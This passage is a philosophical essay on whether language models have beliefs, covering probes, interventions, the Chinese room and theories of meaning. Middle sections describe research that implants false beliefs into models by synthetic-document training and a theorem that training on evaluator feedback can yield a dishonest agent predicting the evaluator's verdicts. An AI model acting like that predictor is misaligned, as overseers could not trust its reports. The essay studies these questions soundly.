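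Dennett pointed out that people seem to believe far too many things for each belief to have its own internal representation. Most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, but few had a representation of this before somebody mentioned it. The usual reply is that people store a core of beliefs and count as believing whatever they would quickly derive from it. Dennett also cited a chess program designer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The rival program often did so, but nothing in it explicitly represented that aim. Fodor answered that particular thoughts must be explicitly represented, but the rules that take a system from one thought to the next need not be. This is a fair answer for a chess program, whose code separates the positions it considers from the rules for evaluating them. It is harder to apply to a neural network,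 which uses the same weights for both.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a descendant of Fodor's view against dispositionalists, Schwitzgebel in particular. Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, reports their main demand, that a theory of belief should explain how beliefs cause behaviour. If a man takes an umbrella because he believes it will rain, his belief seems to be part of what made him take it. But if the belief is only a disposition to take umbrellas, cancel picnics and so on, then citing it is like saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. That explanation isn't empty, but the cause lies in the bonds between the glass's molecules. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that a belief is the inner thing that causes the behaviour.

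They also think that psychologists can discover laws about how people acquire, store and change these inner states. One of their proposals is that people store beliefs in separate fragments. David Lewis once said he had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. A dispositionalist can say that Lewis had mixed dispositions. The fragment theory offers an explanation for the mixture, which is that he kept the three beliefs in different stores and didn't retrieve them together.

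Dispositionalists accept that behaviour has inner causes, but deny that "belief" refers to them. The argument from causation shows only that such causes exist, not that each belief has its own. A single network of connections might produce the dispositions that go with ten thousand beliefs, with no part corresponding to just one of them. For language models, I think the dispute depends mainly on whether individual beliefs have separate causes, which is partly a factual question.

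Block's lookup table fails Fodor's test because no single state produces its replies about the pills. A language model might pass, since one state could shape many different answers. The model computes every reply with the same weights, and a vector it forms early in a text can affect everything it writes later.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, tried to say what such a state would have to be like. They first explain why they look inside the model when the usual methods for people look at choices. An economist who wants to know how sure someone is of a proposition can pay her according to her forecast. If she announces a credence of x, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If her real credence is p, she can expect

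p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p + 2px − x²

dollars, which is highest when x = p. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects 79 cents if she says so and only 70 cents if she claims to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that this would work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Their doubt looks too strong now that Smolin and Wilder have found a single number behind strong models' answers without paying them anything. But the other half of their reason stands. Anyone who has a model's weights can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person.

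They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state should be right about most things the model could be expected to have learned, such as whether Paris is in France. Testers can't use questions like whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, because they don't agree on the answer. Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does so well. The condition resembles the principle of charity and has a similar drawback. A model trained on carefully falsified text might have reasonable beliefs that were nearly all false. Herrmann and Levinstein admit this, but they prefer accuracy because it is much easier to test than reasonableness.

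Coherence means that the values read from the state should be consistent with one another. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Similarly, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The state should also provide values for combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

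Uniformity means that the same kind of internal state, read in the same way, should represent truth across different subjects. A representation that worked for claims about the sizes of numbers but not for claims about the locations of cities would fail this requirement.

Use means that the model must rely on the state, as a believer relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

A thermostat's temperature reading meets two of these conditions, because it is accurate and it controls the boiler. But the thermostat has nothing that stands for "it is cold and it is Tuesday", and its reading covers only one subject, so it mostly fails coherence and uniformity. This seems a more satisfying reason to deny it beliefs than the fact that it is easy to explain. A network could also work out whether each sentence is true and store the result in part of a vector that no later layer reads. That state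 could be accurate, coherent and uniform, but on Fodor's account it wouldn't be a belief, because it would have no effect on what the network does.

Of the conditions, uniformity has the weakest claim to be part of what belief is. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it is meant to let researchers read beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction in a model's activity that separated true sentences from false ones could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. If people turned out to store beliefs about faces and beliefs about sums in different formats, nobody would say they lacked either. The same goes for a model, although its beliefs would be harder to find.

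### Reading a state and changing it

The standard tool for finding such states is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, for example to distinguish true statements from false ones.

1. They collect sentences whose truth they know, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. They run each sentence through the language model and record the vector h that it produces at some layer, usually at the last token.
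3. They fit a formula such as p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), adjusting the vector w and the number b until p is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. The language model's own weights stay as they were.
4. They test the formula on sentences that it has not met before.

The probe receives only h, not the sentence itself. An even simpler method sets w to the average vector for true sentences minus the average for false ones. If those averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), w would be (2, 0), and the probe would classify a new sentence as true if the first number in its vector was above 2. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the method is the same.

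An accurate probe shows that the information is in the vector, but not that the model uses it. A botanist can likewise detect the drought of 1976 in the rings of an oak, though the oak makes no use of that record. A powerful enough probe could also be accurate when the vector records only which sentence the model has read, because the probe might have learned during its own training which sentences are true.

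To test whether a network uses an internal state, researchers change that state and let the rest of the network run. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give an example from grammar. After "I ate these", a model gives "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers find what seems to be the representation of "these" as plural, they can edit it to singular. If "apple" then becomes more likely, the model was using that representation.

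The corresponding test for belief is harder to design because a belief can affect behaviour in many ways, depending on what else the believer thinks and wants. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation functions as a belief. Marks and Tegmark ran a narrower test, in which they asked models to label statements true or false and shifted the activity along the supposed truth direction to see whether the answers changed. Success on this test shows that the state helps the model label sentences, but not that the model uses the same state when it gives advice or makes plans, which matters more to whether the state is a belief.

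The first truth probes did not detect truth, so the question of whether a model uses the representation they found did not arise. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on their own sentences, none of which contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing gets about 50%. Accuracy fell this far even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

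Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid depending on labels by looking for a direction that assigned a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to about 1, as credences should. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too, and argued that many properties besides truth meet the same condition, including being what most Westerners believe. Both results are several years old and concern much weaker models. They count against those probes but not against the idea that a model represents truth.

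In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a prompt to an answer, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe several of the findings. The model chose rhyming words before it wrote the lines that led up to them, and it used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. It also combined facts that it stored separately. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated a representation of Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used its representation of Texas to reach the answer, even though it never wrote the word "Texas".

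Still, a model can have an active representation of Texas without believing that Dallas is in Texas. Chalmers argued in 2025 that research on the insides of AI systems should aim at what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. His ideal is a "thought log" that records a system's relevant beliefs, desires and credences as they change. To produce such a log, researchers would have to distinguish a model that believes Dallas is in Texas from one that is supposing it for an argument or writing dialogue for someone who believes it. Most current methods detect concepts and don't make this distinction.

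### Good evidence of representation, less of action

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of belief into whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first and leave the second open.

They argue that language models meet the conditions that several rival theories set for representation. Some of their best evidence concerns structure. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical colour codes for named shades of red. GPT-3 could then match names to codes for shades of blue, so it seems to have learned from text how the colours are related. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in the activity of Llama 2 models that tracked where places are and when events happened.

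A study by Adam Shai and colleagues comes closest to finding credences. They trained small transformers on sequences produced by processes with hidden states. For example, a machine might switch occasionally between two hidden states, A and B, printing mostly 1s in A and mostly 0s in B. An ideal observer who sees 1, 1, 0, 1 should assign a definite probability to A and revise it after the next digit. The networks were trained only to predict the next symbol, yet their vectors were arranged in the same geometric pattern as the ideal observer's probabilities, even when that pattern was a complicated fractal. These networks were tiny compared with a chatbot, and the hidden states were very different from the subjects of ordinary beliefs, such as kidney disease or the capital of France. Still, the result shows that training on prediction can produce something like credences about the hidden process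 that generates the text.

The evidence about action is more mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein think that writing text can count as acting, since a person who could only act by typing could still have beliefs and desires. They are also impressed by coding agents, which break a large task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when the tests fail. But they mention three complications: a user's prompt sets an agent's goals, an agent typically starts each session from nothing, and its behaviour reflects a mixture of influences from training and instructions with no clear order among them. Only the last seems serious to me. An employee pursuing goals her manager chose can still have beliefs, and so can a man with severe amnesia.

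The last complication is part of a larger problem, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider the greatest threat to machine belief. A small change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour. If a state guides what the model does only under some wordings, it hardly has the role that Fodor requires. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a different agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, but doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply needs evidence from inside the model, because otherwise a defender could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

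Goldstein and Levinstein also answer an argument based on the work of Grace Helton, who holds that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so it may seem unable to meet this condition. But a model can take in new information during a conversation and answer accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that, on Helton's principle, a model might have occurrent beliefs in the form of patterns of activity, while the information in its weights would not count as belief. This would reverse the human case, where nearly all beliefs are dispositional. Excluding the information in the weights also seems too strict, since further training can change the weights.

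### Planting a false belief

Researchers can also study belief-like states by trying to create them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims fell into four groups:

- events from after the model's training data ended, for example that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
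- earlier events that the data contradicted, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022;
- subtle technical falsehoods, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious falsehoods, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance and not the square.

The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for a claim and kept the most effective. For editing, they used an algorithm that directly alters a model's weights to replace one fact with another, such as changing the temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. For the third method, they trained the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents, including news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages to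 keep the model from constantly bringing up the claim.

They then measured what they call belief depth in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks to which the claim was only indirectly relevant. For the claim about hot ovens, such a task might be writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to criticise a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they used probes to compare the model's internal activity on the claim with its activity on true statements.

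Editing worked badly throughout. Prompting worked well on generality, except for egregious claims in practical tasks. But prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure, and probes could distinguish it from what the models took to be true, which looks like acceptance without belief. The models trained on documents did much better. They mostly kept to their claims when challenged, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model that it was wrong. Under the probes, their representations of the claims were similar to those of genuine knowledge, except when the claims contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

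The gravity claim shows that a model can act as if it believes something in one task but not in another. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Schwitzgebel could say that the model is in between believing and not believing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that it has two conflicting representations in different fragments, as in Lewis's railway example. If they are right, researchers should be able to find the two representations and alter one without altering the other.

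Two features of the design limit what these results show. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either. A model that often gave vague answers could therefore still get a high score. More importantly, the study compared implanted claims with what the same model had learned in its ordinary training. If an implanted claim behaves just like the model's knowledge that Paris is in France, the claim is a belief only if that knowledge already involved one.

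Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a prompt instil false beliefs as deeply as further training does. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 false claims, with several hundred documents for each claim and a short label before each document stating the claim. They then put a new false claim in the label and asked questions that depended on it. An answer counted towards the "belief rate" only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning, even in its reasoning, that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

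Despite its low rate, the original model often went along with the claims, but its answers nearly always attributed them to the prompt. Much of the improvement was therefore in treating a claim as the model's own knowledge rather than as something the prompt had supplied. The effect was weaker than that of training a model on one particular claim, especially when a user challenged the answer. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded a model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised the rate further, but they warn that this makes the rate less trustworthy because they were training the model to pass something very close to the test.

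They therefore looked inside the models with a Jacobian lens, which uses a linear map to translate the activity of a middle layer into the form of the final layer, to show which words the activity points towards. They measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared strongly when the label contained a false claim, but in the model with the new training they were no stronger for a false claim than for a true one.

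The lens result suggests that the model wasn't internally rejecting the claim while outwardly accepting it. But the lens only reads the model's internal state and doesn't change it, so the result has the same weakness as a probe's. Finding no mark of falsity also doesn't show that the model believes the claim, because a model that had stopped checking claims in the label at all would give the same reading. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it does.

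### What correct feedback leaves open

If a model has beliefs, it would be useful to train it to report them. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee that a model will do so. "Latent" means hidden from the people asking the questions.

One account represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model, a diagram of variables and their effects on one another, with probabilities attached. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable given what it observes. If a weather agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each, its honest answer is "sunny", even if it turns out to rain. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest and truthful answers coincide, which makes it tempting to reward true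 answers and expect honesty to follow.

They illustrate the difficulty with an agent that judges whether computer code is correct, while a human engineer marks its answers.

1. During training the code is simple enough that the engineer is always right.
2. An agent that reports whether the code is correct and one that predicts what the engineer will say therefore give the same answers in training and earn the same reward.
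3. The training method has no preference between agents that do equally well in training.
4. So it may produce the predictor. When the agent later meets code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the predictor will call the code correct, even though its own model of the world says otherwise.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, and it shows only that the method may produce a dishonest agent. A stronger companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that is fully capable at earning the reward is dishonest. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that each question refers unambiguously to one variable.

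The theorem is therefore narrower than the title suggests. It applies only to training methods that do not favour one equally capable agent over another and whose feedback depends only on what the agent does. A method that used information about the agent's internal workings, or that happened to favour honest agents for some other reason, could avoid the result. The theorem also does not show that any machine has beliefs, because Friedl and colleagues assume this when they give the agent a causal model.

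The theorem does bear on how to find out what a machine believes. The honest agent and the predictor may say different things about the code even if they have the same beliefs about it, but their answers in training don't distinguish them. Their answers about harder code would differ, but the developers can't mark those answers. Even a dispositionalist therefore has a strong reason to examine the agents' internal workings, since the dispositions that would distinguish them are the ones the developers are least able to check.

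### Two things called belief

Curry thinks that dispositionalists and representationalists are mostly describing different things. On his view, dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel may be right about what Curry calls attitudes of belief, which are patterns of dispositions to act, react, think and feel as if the world were a certain way. People ascribe these attitudes to each other and to their pets in everyday life. Representationalists such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum may also be right about cognitive states of belief, which are inner parts that cognitive scientists posit to explain how a mind produces behaviour.

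Curry says that his cats pace and meow because they believe it is dinner time. He needs no theory of their brains to say this, because he is fitting their behaviour to a rough model of what it is for a cat to take it to be dinner time. His model for a person would be different, since a person might be expected to complain in words. Whether cats also have cognitive states of belief depends on unfinished research, and they might have the attitude without the state. The reverse is also possible. By a demanding standard, believing that it is dinner time might require being able to think about time itself. Cats might then lack the attitude but still have the same inner state that helps to produce it in people.

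For machines, the proposal separates two questions that call for different evidence. To find out whether a chatbot has the attitude of believing that Paris is in France, we would ask how well its dispositions fit a suitable model, perhaps one made for chatbots, as Curry's is made for cats. Tests like Smolin and Wilder's provide direct evidence of this fit. To find out whether the chatbot has a cognitive state of belief, we would use probes and interventions. The thermostat is a poor candidate for either kind of belief. Curry says he would be wrong to ascribe a belief to his thermostat if he took it to be keen to tell him how cold the house was, and its single reading plays very little of the role that a cognitive state of belief plays in a person.

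The two questions could have different answers for a language model. Suppose developers train a model to say, when asked, that it has no view on whether a certain drug is safe, but a state that represents the drug as dangerous still steers its medical advice. The model might lack the attitude by a standard that gives weight to what believers say, but there would be good reason to think it has the inner state. Someone deciding whether to trust its advice would care more about the inner state.

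The distinction is useful, but it makes the dispute look more verbal than it is. Fodor and his successors think that inner states explain why the everyday practice of attributing beliefs works, so the practice would be undermined if nothing inside people matched their beliefs. Curry disagrees, and says that people would have attitudes of belief even if cognitive states of belief didn't exist. Researchers may be able to test this on language models before they can test it on brains. They might one day understand a model well enough to know that it answers, advises and plans exactly as if it believed that Paris is in France, but that no state in it corresponds to that belief. Curry could still say it had the attitude if it also had whatever dispositions to think and feel his account requires, whereas Fodor would have to say that it had never believed anything about Paris.

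## Whether belief needs grounded meaning or consciousness

On Fodor's account, a machine can have beliefs only if its internal states mean something. Many critics of AI think no computer's states mean anything, because a computer processes symbols by their shape, regardless of what they stand for. Some also think only conscious things can have beliefs. A machine might meet one requirement but not the other, so they need to be considered separately.

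### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers weren't stated in the text. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers conclude that he didn't eat it. Schank's programs could draw such conclusions because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants, and enthusiasts said that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle replied with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

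Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters by shape and passing other characters back. He doesn't know that they call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call what he passes back answers. He eventually follows the rules so well that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. They also send him stories and questions in English, which he understands. When he reads an English story about a man who is served a burnt hamburger, he comes to believe that the man didn't eat it, but when he works through the same story in Chinese, he passes out the characters for "No, he didn't" without knowing that there was a story.

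He concludes that a computer running the program would understand no more Chinese than he does, since the program gives it nothing that he lacks. He later turned the argument into a derivation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives in its 1990 form:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols purely by shape.
2. Minds have semantic contents. Thoughts are about things.
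3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough for it.
4. So running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor is enough for having one.

Searle adds that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. It need not resemble a brain in other ways, just as a tractor can pull a plough at least as well as a horse but has little else in common with one. Searle allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and compares the question of whether other materials could produce thought to whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

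If the argument is sound, no system believes anything just because it runs the right program. This is compatible with machines having beliefs, and Searle says they can, since humans are machines of a kind. The argument also leaves open whether any particular computer has beliefs. A critic who concludes that a computer has none must add that it has nothing else that could give its states meaning, such as suitable connections with the things they are about.

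The first premise also has a problem, because a program on paper is purely formal but a computer running one is a physical object with causes and effects. David Chalmers made this point in 1996 by parodying the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. Searle answers this kind of objection by saying that something without the computer's physical properties, such as a network of water pipes, could run the same program. But that shows only that the program doesn't guarantee those properties, which the computer may still have.

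### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

Some of Searle's first critics granted that the man understands no Chinese but said that he is only part of a system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters. According to this "systems reply", the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argues, and he would still understand no Chinese.

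This answer assumes that a man must understand anything that a process inside him understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an earlier case that casts doubt on this. In 1948 Alan Turing wrote about a "paper machine", a chess program in plain English for a person to follow step by step. The person needn't know the rules of chess, or even that "N-KB3" is a move. If he memorised the program, he still couldn't say what a knight was, although his opponent would see sensible moves. It is debatable whether anything in this arrangement knows how to play chess, and the man's ignorance doesn't settle the question.

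Searle considers the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. He objects that the English subsystem knows the stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". But his account of the Chinese subsystem describes what the man knows about the characters. The systems reply concerns what the process he carries out might know, and Searle has no independent access to that.

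He also objects that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since somebody could describe digestion as information processing. That objection is fair against anyone who sets the standard so low, but an interpretationist sets it higher. The room's replies form a long, sensible conversation about restaurants, whereas anyone who claimed to find such a conversation in a stomach would have to make it up.

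According to the robot reply, the computer in the room doesn't understand because it is isolated from the world. If it sat inside a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would have some connection with hamburgers, and it would understand. Searle points out that this concedes his main claim, because it adds causal relations with the world to the manipulation of symbols. He is right, but many people who think machines can have minds are willing to concede it, and Fodor took up the robot reply himself. Searle then repeats the experiment with the man inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands no Chinese. This answer is weaker, because defenders of the robot reply claim that the camera helps give the robot's symbols their meaning, not that the man would learn anything.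 A man who doesn't know where the symbols come from can't easily judge whether the camera does this.

In the brain-simulator reply to Searle, a program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story. If the machine doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see why she does. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a man operating water pipes. The man turns valves on and off as an English rulebook directs, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. He says the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to produce intentional states.

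Paul and Patricia Churchland proposed a similar arrangement in 1990, in which many people work in parallel, each doing a small part of the job, as a neuron does. Searle replied that a whole "Chinese gym" of such people would understand nothing, individually or together. A functionalist has to accept that the pipes or the gym might understand Chinese, and many people will count that against functionalism. But David Cole had already given a reason to distrust such reactions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. He imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. These neurons would wrongly find it incredible that they could together produce someone who understands English by squirting chemicals at one another.

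Searle's critics also combined the three replies by imagining a robot with a simulated brain and perfectly human behaviour. Searle agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with intentionality until we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. His view then faces the difficulty interpretationists faced when they tried to exclude thermostats, because whether the robot has beliefs seems to depend on whether somebody has found another explanation of its behaviour.

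### The disputed premise

The Chinese room thought experiment is supposed to support the third premise, that syntax isn't enough for semantics. Critics say this premise assumes the conclusion. Functionalists hold that a state has its meaning because of the part it plays in the right kind of processing, but if the premise is true, no processing of symbols could be enough. Anyone who already accepts the premise doesn't need the rest of the argument. The only reason functionalists are given to accept it is that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, which they never disputed.

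The Churchlands illustrated the fault with a story about light. A man doubts James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. He moves a magnet around in a dark room, which according to the theory produces such waves, and the room stays dark. He concludes that electromagnetic waves aren't enough for light, but the waves he produced have far too low a frequency for anyone to see. The Chinese room may mislead us in the same way because it is so much smaller and slower than anything that could hold a conversation. If a language model used a trillion weights for each token, a man doing its arithmetic by hand at one multiplication a second would take over 30,000 years to produce a single token.

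Many functionalists do accept a weaker version of the premise, that a formal pattern in a computer may not be enough by itself to determine what the pattern is about. A column of figures, for example, may record the rainfall in Kent or the goals a football club scored each month, and nothing in the figures determines which. If the same is true of patterns in a computer, something outside them has to help determine their meaning. That would be a serious problem for Schank's programs, but not for a machine with the right connections to the world. It leaves open whether a system that has learned only from text has such connections.

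### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. A notices nothing wrong as long as they exchange small talk. Then she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus can say "Cool idea, great job!", because B has said such things before, but it has no idea what coconuts or ropes are. When a bear chases A and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help.

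Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Millière and Buckner treat this as a version of what Stevan Harnad called the grounding problem in 1990. For example, someone who knows no Chinese can't learn what the characters mean from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone, because it defines them only with more characters.

The octopus story now looks wrong as a prediction about behaviour. A current chatbot can give A sensible advice about bears, partly because its training text contains far more about bears than two islanders could ever write. But the octopus's useless reply was only meant to illustrate its lack of understanding. An octopus that had intercepted the whole internet might save A's life but, on Bender and Koller's view, would still not know what a bear is. Whether they are right depends on what gives a state its content.

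### Three theories of content

Causal theories hold that a state is about whatever reliably causes it. Coconuts are among the causes of a language model's internal state for "coconut", since people came across coconuts and wrote the text that shaped the model. The length of this causal chain needn't be a problem, since an equally long one connects Aristotle to people who think about him now. A more serious problem is explaining how such a state could ever be mistaken. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that flies usually cause but bees sometimes cause too. On a simple causal theory, the state is about flies-or-bees, so the frog is never wrong. Such a theory also can't explain why the language model's state isn't just about the word "coconut", which triggers it far more directly than the fruit does.

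According to teleological theories, a state is about what it has the function of tracking, and it misrepresents when something else triggers it. The frog's state is about flies because catching flies kept its ancestors alive. In a language model, training takes the place of evolution. Pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict the next token, so at first sight the model's states have only the function of tracking words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that post-training can add another function. Developers favour factually accurate answers at that stage, so training keeps internal states partly because they help the model get facts about the world right.

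A sceptic can reply that human raters reward what they *think* is accurate, which would give the states the function of tracking the raters' approval. Friedl and her colleagues relied on the same gap between the truth and an evaluator's opinion. The gap is narrower when a reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers reward a model for code that passes its tests. Teleological theories also have an odd consequence for humans. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact physical copy of him. The copy would have no history of selection, so on these theories it would have no beliefs at first, even though it would walk to his house and start work on an article.

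Inferential-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, hold that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of reasoning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used this idea in 2022 to defend language models. They pointed out that nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, yet people understand the phrase because they know how it connects with energy, friction and failed patents. Text is full of evidence about such connections. This is the theory most favourable to a system trained on text alone, but Ned Block's original version also required links to perception and action. Millière and Buckner mention another well-known difficulty, which is that if every connection contributes to a concept's meaning, any change in what someone thinks about energy alters the meaning of everything else she thinks.

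Images and robot bodies matter more on some of these theories than on others. On a causal theory, a camera lets coconuts affect a model's coconut state by a path that doesn't go through the word. On Block's theory, a camera and a robot arm provide the missing perception and action. On a teleological theory, images and bodies may make no difference, and Millière and Buckner conclude that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. Training for accuracy might give a text-only model's states the right functions, and a camera won't give a state the function of tracking coconuts unless training selects the state for tracking them.

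### Answering to the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) asks what a system must be able to do before it makes sense to say that it has beliefs. He takes no stand on what the models' words mean. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might casually say that both of them knew. But if she doubted Bob, he could look at a map, ask somebody who had been there, or argue the point with her, none of which BOT can do.

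Shanahan argues that a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can update its beliefs in response to evidence from that world. A bare language model can't do this because it has no access to anything outside text against which to check the words it predicts. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan illustrates the difference with a nursery rhyme. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

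He distinguishes the bare model from the larger systems that contain it. He argues that ascribing beliefs to the model is a category mistake, like saying that Wikipedia believes things. Ascribing beliefs to a whole system makes sense, but it is still false to say that a simple one like BOT has them. He then considers what might be added to such a system.

- **Reference works.** A system might regularly consult Wikipedia and edit its own model to correct mistakes. Shanahan says that treating it as a believer would then be "more compelling". He adds that when Alice looks something up, more happens than a change in her model of word sequences, because she is a language-using animal who shares a world with others.
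- **Images.** A model that looks at a photograph and says "dog" may be responding to a kennel that often appears beside dogs. Talk of belief would be less problematic if the system made guesses about an image, had some way to check them, and learned from the results. Most systems of the time didn't.
- **Robots.** A system called SayCan used a language model to suggest steps for clearing up a spill, such as finding a sponge, while another module used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were possible. Shanahan thinks this may connect words with perception and action, but the robot uses language for very little, and its model learned words from text without talking to anyone.

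Shanahan wrote this in 2022 and revised it in early 2023. Many AI systems now routinely do what he mostly had to imagine. Agents that book flights or write code change their answers in response to outside evidence, at least within a session, and during that time they seem to meet his condition. What they learn often lasts only as long as the conversation or their notes, which limits what they can come to believe.

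Shanahan's point about Alice's shared world introduces a different requirement from the one he began with. An alien scientist who had never lived among humans could still check her beliefs against the evidence, and it would be strange to deny that she had any. Shanahan may not disagree, because he says he isn't assuming a metaphysical fact about who "really" believes. He asks whether we would still want to use the word once we knew how the system worked. On that reading, his advice about BOT is good, but his reasons for withholding the word from an agent that tests what it says are much weaker.

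### Outputs without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot doesn't even say anything.

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.
3. So what language models produce has no literal meaning.

If this is right, a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" hasn't asserted it, and the output is no evidence that the model believes it.

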